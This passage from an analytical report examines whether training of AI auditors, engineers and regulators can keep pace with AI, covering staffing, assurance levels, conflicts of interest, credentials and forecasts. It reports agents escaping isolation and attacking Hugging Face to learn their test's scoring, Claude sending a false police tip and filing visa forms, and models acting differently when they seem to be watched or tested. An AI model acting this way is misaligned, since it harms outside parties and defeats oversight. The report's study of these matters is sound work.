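Sixty people are more than twice METR's technical staff but only a tenth of the 600 technical safety researchers McAleese counted worldwide in 2025, which is probably an undercount. Their salaries would total about $24 million a year at the middle of METR's March pay range. Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a lack of skilled people was holding it back.

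### Numbers or rare skills

A total of 60 people covers very different jobs. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* divides audits into five kinds, which examine a model's behaviour, its training, its deployment, the company's security and its governance. A lawyer who can judge a company's decision-making records usually can't help determine whether a model has learned to deceive its testers.

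Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because auditors can't examine a role they have nobody for. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also reports Chiodo's view that auditors need access to people above all, because having a million documents would leave them as stuck as having none.

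If Chiodo is right, the scarcest speciality limits the number of audits. Suppose each of the ten people on a team has a different speciality and can join four evaluations a year. Completing 24 evaluations a year would then take six people in every speciality. If only three independent people in the world understood, say, how companies train their largest models, auditors could complete at most twelve evaluations a year, and the other 54 people would have half their time free. Hiring more lawyers or new graduates would not increase the number of evaluations.

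Real teams are more flexible than the calculation assumes. People can learn a second speciality, a rare expert can advise several teams for a few days each, and auditors already use AI to read transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR needed roughly $400,000 worth of such analysis to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But the calculation is still a better guide than the headcount to where problems will start.

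In August 2026 METR disclosed that somebody had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anybody noticed. It also disclosed a fault in a public website that exposed unpublished test data. Ottenheimer, a security specialist and a harsh critic, connects these lapses with METR's search for a cyberforensics expert. A staff of 35 can be excellent at measuring what a model can do and still lack the experienced security team an organisation needs if AI companies are to trust it with their secrets.

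No course can teach auditors some of the skills they need, because nobody has developed them yet. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that models on average gave slightly more cautious answers when the user seemed to be an employee of an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones don't, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't know how to solve this.

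A firm legal requirement might bring in people who already have the skills. Chris Painter, METR's president, expects more AI company employees to move to organisations like his once regulation is clear, and thinks the field could then grow very quickly. He has an interest in that outcome, but the argument is plausible, since evaluators now work without shares at organisations whose access to models depends on AI companies' goodwill. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, would be glad to see the field grow tenfold. That would probably take many years if it relied on training beginners, because experienced supervisors are already scarce.

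So 60 suitable people probably exist, but most of them work for the companies that they would have to audit.

### Assurance levels

Auditors also need to say how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this. At a low level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mostly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

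- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general.
- **Level 2** requires more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- **Level 3** would require auditors to verify much more for themselves. The methods and organisations for it do not exist yet.
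- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any serious deception by the company. It is also out of reach for now.

The levels help with a problem that financial auditors know well, which is that the public reads more into a clean report than the auditor meant. The number of auditors also means little unless readers know what the audits cover. Sixty people might be plenty for Level 1 but far too few for Level 2, where auditors can't rely on a company's statements and have to check each one.

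Some of the work on higher levels concerns equipment rather than people. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops audit standards, tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with questions that Google could not see. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted questions and the encrypted model were then loaded into a protected part of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could read the results. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The method could stop companies from training their models on the test questions and let auditors test a model without holding a copy. It does not help auditors judge how a company makes decisions, and testing for harmful content is much simpler than testing for deception.

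Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, and to choose their own methods instead of confirming the company's. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A separate nonprofit, modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. As of November 2026, neither the programme nor the nonprofit was operating. Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that the continuous auditing in the Massachusetts bill was "a really intensive ask" but not insurmountable.

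### Conflicts of interest

The people who understand frontier models best have usually worked for the companies that make them, and many were paid partly in shares. Barnes used to work at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, who later contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Such experience makes auditors harder to fool, but it can also leave them with friends at the company, a financial stake in its success or hopes of returning.

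The wording of a conflict rule determines how many companies an auditor can work on. If the rule covered only former employers, an auditor who left one of eight companies could still audit the other seven. If it covered anyone with shares in any AI developer, and she still held some, she could not audit any of the eight until she sold them, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A rule about that company alone would still allow an evaluator to own shares in a rival and gain from a damaging report.

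Cooling-off periods, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, would reduce the supply of auditors just when a new law required them. Suppose a law required 60 auditors within two years, and half of them had to come from AI companies. With a two-year cooling-off period, those 30 people would have to resign by the day the law passed. A short exemption for the first group of auditors, with their past employment made public, would be better than either a strict rule or no rule.

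Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes critically about the field, thinks evaluators are already too close to the industry. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that issued an open letter on how evaluators should work inside companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples of people who move between the members, their funders and AI companies. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer, and advised Transluce when it was starting up. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which lists an insurance company as his affiliation.

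A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines the Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman finds that the employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose a rival developer's stake in their organisation, but nothing expressly stops that rival from controlling it. Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the rules can't address the fear of losing access next time, the worry Chan described to Axios.

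Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a crank claim, so he has little sympathy for the reasons many evaluators do this work. But his list of gaps doesn't depend on that view, and the Forum could close most of them by rewriting its rules. Only a law that gives auditors a right of entry, however, could remove the fear of losing access.

Shared funding is harder to judge. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, though it does accept free use of the companies' models. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation as well as funds linked to the movement.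 A donor who worries about AI would be more likely to push an evaluator towards alarming findings than reassuring ones, while a donor with shares in an AI company might do the opposite. If evaluators disclosed their funding, readers would at least know which pressure to look for.

Even an auditor with no shares and no history at the company can lose independence by working there. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving auditors between companies every year or two would help, but they would lose time learning how each new company works, and there are few people to rotate.

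### Certificates in AI auditing

Several credentials in AI auditing and governance are already available, mostly from bodies that trained other kinds of auditor or compliance officer. ISACA, the computer auditors' association, offers certificates in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk. It plans to add one in AI governance in early 2027 (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose members mostly handle data protection, has offered a certificate in AI governance since 2024.

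The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets standards for organisations rather than people. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation should have for managing AI. Independent certifiers audit organisations against it, and a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those certifiers. Private training companies sell courses for people who want to lead these audits.

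| Credential | Entry conditions | Study time | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | An existing audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's CISA | No set hours | Governance and risk, running AI systems, audit methods |
| IAPP Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional | None | At least 30 hours advised | Laws and standards, and governing how organisations build and use AI |
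| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor course | Usually none for the course, though some issuers ask for work experience before granting the full title | Usually about five days | Checking an organisation's management system against the standard |

None of these credentials requires candidates to show that they can check a model's alignment. ISACA and the IAPP use multiple-choice examinations, so candidates never have to test a model. Someone could hold all three credentials without knowing how to tell whether a coding model had improved or had learned to exploit its tests. ARENA's five-week course comes closer, with a week on evaluations, but it does not lead to a recognised credential.

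The certificates suit some parts of an audit better than others. An Illinois auditor comparing a company's promises with its records would use much of what ISACA teaches, and a large consultancy could train people for that work within months. The evaluations in the Massachusetts bill, however, need people who can design tests that a capable model won't recognize as tests. If lawmakers accept the existing certificates as proof of competence for both jobs, companies will easily find certified auditors, but some of those auditors will be unable to tell whether a model is safe.

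## Can training keep pace with AI?

At recent growth rates, between 1,900 and 3,000 people will work on AI safety in 2028, and between 2,900 and 5,900 in 2030. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how fast AI improves, and serious forecasters' timelines differ by more than twenty years.

### People and computing power

The projections start from McAleese's 2025 count of about 1,100 people and use two annual growth rates from the same data, 40 per cent for the whole field and 21 per cent for technical staff. Applying the 21 per cent rate to everybody is a cautious assumption, because his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put growth among non-technical staff at about 30 per cent.

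People after *t* years = 1,100 × (1 + growth rate)^*t*

| Year | People at 21% a year | People at 40% a year | AI computing power at 2.5 times a year (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1 |
| 2028 | 1,900 | 3,000 | 16 |
| 2030 | 2,900 | 5,900 | 98 |

If McAleese missed half of the field, every headcount in the table would double, but that equals only about two years of growth at the higher rate and less than four at the lower one. His record suggests that simple projections can be too low. In 2022 his model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, but he then counted 604, partly because his newer list was more complete.

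The computing figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the 2023 rate at about six times a year. The total stock of computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but that growth will eventually slow to 2.5 times a year if sales keep growing at that rate.

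On these assumptions, computing power per safety specialist rises sixfold to ninefold by 2028 and 18-fold to 38-fold by 2030. The 2030 figures are less reliable because five years of growth at 2.5 times a year would need far more factories, power stations and customers.

The number of AI agents could grow faster still, because newer chips are better at running them. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of the most capable agents. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. In 2028 there would then be the equivalent of 47,000 to 370,000 AI workers for each safety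 specialist, and no training programme could supply enough people to watch them individually.

### Why checking need not grow as fast

An auditor examines a model and the company that built it, and buying more chips doesn't increase the number of either. If an evaluator finds that a model deceives its testers, the finding applies to every copy. The earlier estimate of 60 person-years a year came from multiplying the number of companies, the evaluations each one needs and the size of the team, so it doesn't depend on computing power.

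Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture at intervals, and again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes from day to day. Only the monitoring grows as AI is used more, and people would do little of it.

Sampling also helps. If an agent does something dangerous in one session out of every 10,000, a monitor has to check about 30,000 random sessions (three divided by the rate) to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That number is about the same whether the company runs a million sessions or a billion. Financial auditors use the same principle when they test a sample of invoices.

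A failure rate that is tolerable in a small system may not be tolerable in a large one. One bad session in 10,000 means 100 incidents in a million sessions and 100,000 in a billion. To allow no more than 100 incidents in a billion sessions, a regulator would have to require a rate a thousand times lower, and confirming that rate would take a sample a thousand times larger. The amount of checking would then grow with use, and AI would have to do most of it.

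Human work also grows wherever people have to approve what AI produces. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human reviewers couldn't keep up. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people meet AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that use it rather than through its developers. Each of those companies needs someone to judge whether a tool is safe for its purpose.

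A few hundred good auditors might be enough for the frontier developers, even with a hundred times as much computing power. The demand that grows with deployment falls mostly on doctors, lawyers, accountants and programmers, whose schools are still deciding how much of this to teach.

### How much time there may be

The shortest serious estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

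Their main reason was a report by METR, an outside evaluator, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model.

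They then projected the trend in several ways. Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but they all use evidence from the past year or so about AI's effect on research, and much of it comes from one company. Outsiders also can't check the number that moved the forecast most, because of Anthropic's redactions.

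The group's dates also move a lot. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they revised to about 75 per cent by July. Their scenario was too fast, but by less than many critics expected.

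A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave far later dates. They answered between 20 April and 11 May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which set a demanding test. A commercial AI system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel would also have to agree that such a system exists.

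The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by their chances for each date gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

The groups' forecasts differ partly because one is about replacing AI researchers and the other is about beating professionals in every office occupation. But the AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will beat top experts at nearly everything, which is close to the panel's milestone. The project gives this about a 50% chance of happening before 2028, while the panel thinks even 2039 is early for its milestone, so they can't both be right.

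The panel did poorly on its own short-term question. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take an expert about three and a half hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had greatly underestimated it, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

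Todd's comparison suggests that the panel's dates are probably too late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression, marking only one of five settled predictions as correct. But its editors collect the loudest public predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong, so Todd's comparison is the better guide to how careful forecasters have done.

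Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced fast, and open-ended work. In their first test of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

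On this view, schools and examiners have more time but no less work. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to be widely available, so many more institutions would need people who can judge these models. They also treat alignment as only one part of the defence against AI's risks, so training a few thousand alignment specialists wouldn't be enough, even if it went perfectly.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

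Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised a Toronto audience in 2016 to stop training radiologists, saying that within five years AI would read medical images better than they did. Hospitals ignored him, and AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. The Times also reported that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by more than half since his prediction.

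Image software did improve, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for their reports. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice and trained no radiologists for five years, the profession would eventually have lost five of its 35 yearly cohorts, or about 14 per cent of its workforce. Restarting would have been slow, since an American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school.

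Hinton's mistake is a good reason to keep training people even when they are forecast to become unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that AI researchers are safe from replacement. Licences, hospital rules and malpractice law help protect radiologists, whereas an AI company can hand its own research to AI without asking anybody. Auditors and regulators fall in between, because AI may do much of their analysis but a court or a minister will still want a person to sign the conclusion.

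Training too many alignment specialists also does less harm than training too few. Fellowships last months, and the skills are useful for other work in software and statistics. If AI makes the graduates unnecessary in 2029, they will have lost a year or two.

### Which drivers are present

Some of the forces that pushed other professions to reform are already acting on AI, though several are weak.

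| Driver | Present for AI in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Partly: the Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody |
| Legal or insurance requirement | Partly: Illinois has passed an audit requirement and Massachusetts may follow |
| Outside money | Yes: donors and AI companies pay for fellowships |
| Single accrediting body | No, only a proposal |
| Cheap way to practise | Partly: anybody can test small open models, but few people can test frontier ones |
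| Single dominant employer | No: several companies compete for the same people |
| Decision-makers suffer when training is poor | Partly: companies risk lawsuits and embarrassment, but outsiders would bear much of the harm |

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the closest AI equivalent so far to the Portland crash or Three Mile Island. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

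The break-in had several features of an accident that leads to reform. It was public, its danger was easy to understand, and reformers had proposals ready. By mid-November Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give outside evaluators more access. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that weak safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

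None of this required anyone to be trained, but the air mail deaths and Three Mile Island each led to more training or a harder examination within a year. No regulator licenses the people who run AI tests, so there was no examination to change. Illinois passed its audit law in the same month as the break-in, too soon for the break-in to have been the main cause. Five months is a short time to judge, since the nuclear industry took nine months to set up its institute. So far, the break-in has led to more access for evaluators but has not increased their number.

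Smaller incidents may add to the pressure. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted visa forms on a real government website. The company responded sensibly by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet, but like the other fixes, this changed the equipment and not the training of the people using it.

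A worse disaster is quite likely at some point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, the experts' figure would imply about 4 per cent a year, or roughly 15 per cent over the next four years. So, apart from the harm a disaster would do, reformers who expect AI to move fast shouldn't count on one to force training in time.

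Insurers and government buyers could act sooner. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as defence and health care. Governments can impose such conditions on their purchases without waiting for a general law, as the US Defense Department did with computer security certificates.

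### Can AI do the checking?

AI can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass safety rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, ran the training, and tried to improve several safety scores at once while keeping most of the model's general ability.

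The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvements also held on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they worked on. The methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

The result was possible because Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can already measure. An agent can try a hundred methods and keep the one with the best score. But somebody first had to notice that models flatter their users and then design a way to measure it. The score may also be wrong for the faults that worry auditors most, such as a model behaving well only when it recognises a test.

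AI does much worse at judging research that has no score. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for guessing. Wang (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026) reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

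With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Even the best model may have been little better than guessing, and the newer models weren't necessarily worse than the old one. Still, the test gives no evidence that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get better in other ways. The experts' verdicts could also be wrong, since nobody knows yet which proposals will work.

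Using many AI judges wouldn't reliably solve this. If eleven judges were each right 60 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right 75 per cent of the time, almost as often as a human. But eleven copies of one model mostly make the same mistakes. Models from different developers would be more independent, though they learn from much of the same text.

The saving from AI in an audit depends heavily on how long people take to check its work. If AI does a share *s* of the work, and checking takes a fraction *c* of the time that doing it by hand would take, then

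human work left = total work × (1 − *s* + *s* × *c*)

Audits of eight companies might need 60 person-years of work. If AI did 60 per cent of that work, and checking it took a quarter of the time needed to do it by hand, people would still have to do 33 person-years. If AI did 90 per cent, they would do about 20. If checking took as long as doing the work by hand, AI would save no time. The coding study in The Wire suggests that reviewing can use up much of the time saved, and auditors have an extra reason to review carefully, because the model helping them may come from the company they are auditing.

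AI is therefore most useful for reading transcripts, repeating tests and fixing measurable faults. It can't yet replace the senior people who decide what to test and whether the results are convincing, and the field already has too few of them.

### Waiting for the checkers

The other remedy is to slow AI down until enough people can check it. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher before they build one. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, citing opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

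Several of the past reforms included a slowdown, in which access to the new tool or product depended on the number of people able to handle it. Roosevelt halted the Army's air mail flights, and the hospital in Ludwigshafen restricted the keyhole operation to six surgeons. American drug companies have to wait for the FDA's decision, so a shortage of reviewers delays drugs instead of letting unchecked ones through.

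A similar rule for AI could slow development without stopping it. Suppose a law required an independent evaluation before each major release, and there were only 30 qualified auditors when 60 were needed. If each evaluation took two and a half person-years, the 30 auditors could complete 12 a year. Eight companies could then each release a major new model about every eight months instead of every four. The companies would have a strong reason to pay for more auditors, as drug makers did when slow reviews were costing them sales.

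A rule that applies only at release would miss the danger from models that companies use only internally. Hobbhahn has complained that testing before release comes too late, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, monitoring and stricter isolation would all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people who designed the containment. A rule would also have to cover training and internal use, and enforcing it would require inspectors inside the company.

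A pause also does little unless somebody uses the time. At current growth rates, one extra year adds only 21 to 40 per cent to the number of safety specialists. The Army had eight years between the air mail deaths and its 1942 inquiry and still had too few instructors. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI by more than a year, but companies can keep selling the systems, so the delay gives checkers more time without reducing what they will have to check.

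The strongest objection is that one country or company can't slow down alone without helping its rivals. American medical schools had the same difficulty until state boards began to refuse licences to graduates of weak schools. AI has no international equivalent of those boards. A national rule would still be more useful than it might seem, because 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. American law could therefore reach most of it, though Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the methods for building a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

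### Forecasts for engineers, auditors and regulators

The table gives rough odds that training keeps pace in two cases. With fast progress, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027 or 2028. With slow progress, it arrives in 2035 or later, and organisations set the pace. Both sets of odds are as of the date this AI arrives. If it arrives between 2029 and 2034, the odds would fall between the two.

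| Group | What keeping pace means | Fast progress | Slow progress | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | At least half of the people who train frontier models have taken a substantial course in testing for misalignment | 35% | 70% | Companies train their own staff in working hours |
| Auditors | Independent teams can evaluate every leading company's models about every four months | 20% | 60% | A law gives auditors a right of entry, and experienced company staff move across |
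| Regulators | A public body that can stop a release has enough technical staff to judge the evidence for itself | 15% | 50% | Governments pay specialists much more than they do now |

These odds are judgements, and another careful reader of the same evidence might reasonably move any of them by 15 points. They start from the historical record. Of the ten past cases that began with a new tool or a newly recognised need, only airline instrument flying had a general training requirement within six years, the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2028. Seven of the ten eventually had one. The odds for the fast case are above one in ten because keeping pace here doesn't require a compulsory examination, and because a small field can grow much faster than medicine.

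**Engineers** have the best odds because a few companies employ nearly all of them. The System Development Corporation showed that one employer can train its staff quickly, and a company with a few thousand researchers could probably put them through a five-week course like ARENA's within a few years. But the companies are racing each other, and a course takes researchers away from work on the next model. If AI progresses quickly, the odds depend on whether an incident or a lawsuit frightens managers enough to give up that time. If companies leave training to volunteers and outside fellowships, 35 per cent is too high, and something like 10 per cent would be more realistic.

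Even a company that trained everybody might not have a safe model. Its engineers would recognise more faults and write better tests, but they couldn't apply a method that nobody has invented. If progress were fast, AI would also soon do most of the research and engineers would judge its proposals, a task that AI judges did badly in the TASTE experiment.

There are fewer **auditors**, but only a small number are needed. The main question is whether suitable people will leave their jobs at AI companies. If AI progresses fast, a law would have to pass, take effect and attract them within about two years. American audit firms had about as long under Sarbanes-Oxley, but they could draw on an established profession. If no law gives auditors a right of entry, companies will continue to decide how long and how deeply outsiders can look, and the odds that training keeps pace fall to about 5 per cent.

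If AI progresses slowly, AI auditors could build their field much as computer auditors did, but faster. The Illinois law creates steady work, and accountants and consultants could check records while specialists examine the models. The most likely failure is certifying too many people with too little skill. The law might then seem to work for years, just as Wirecard received clean audits for years, and the number of certificates would not reveal the shortage of skilled auditors.

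**Regulators** have the lowest odds because they need both technical staff and legal power, which no government has yet combined at this scale. Britain's institute has the technical staff but began without legal power. The European AI Office has legal power, but only some of its staff are technical. A government could combine the two quickly after a serious disaster, which accounts for perhaps a third of their 15 per cent chance. Without a disaster, legislation and public hiring are unlikely to finish before 2029.

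If AI progress is slow, a government would have time to hire, as the FDA did once companies paid fees. But if it paid AI specialists the same as other officials, it would probably lose many of them to industry, as the FDA lost reviewers, and come to depend on auditors whose work it couldn't evaluate. If it raised salaries for technical staff to within, say, 25 per cent of METR's, the odds of training keeping pace with slow progress would be closer to 65 per cent than 50.
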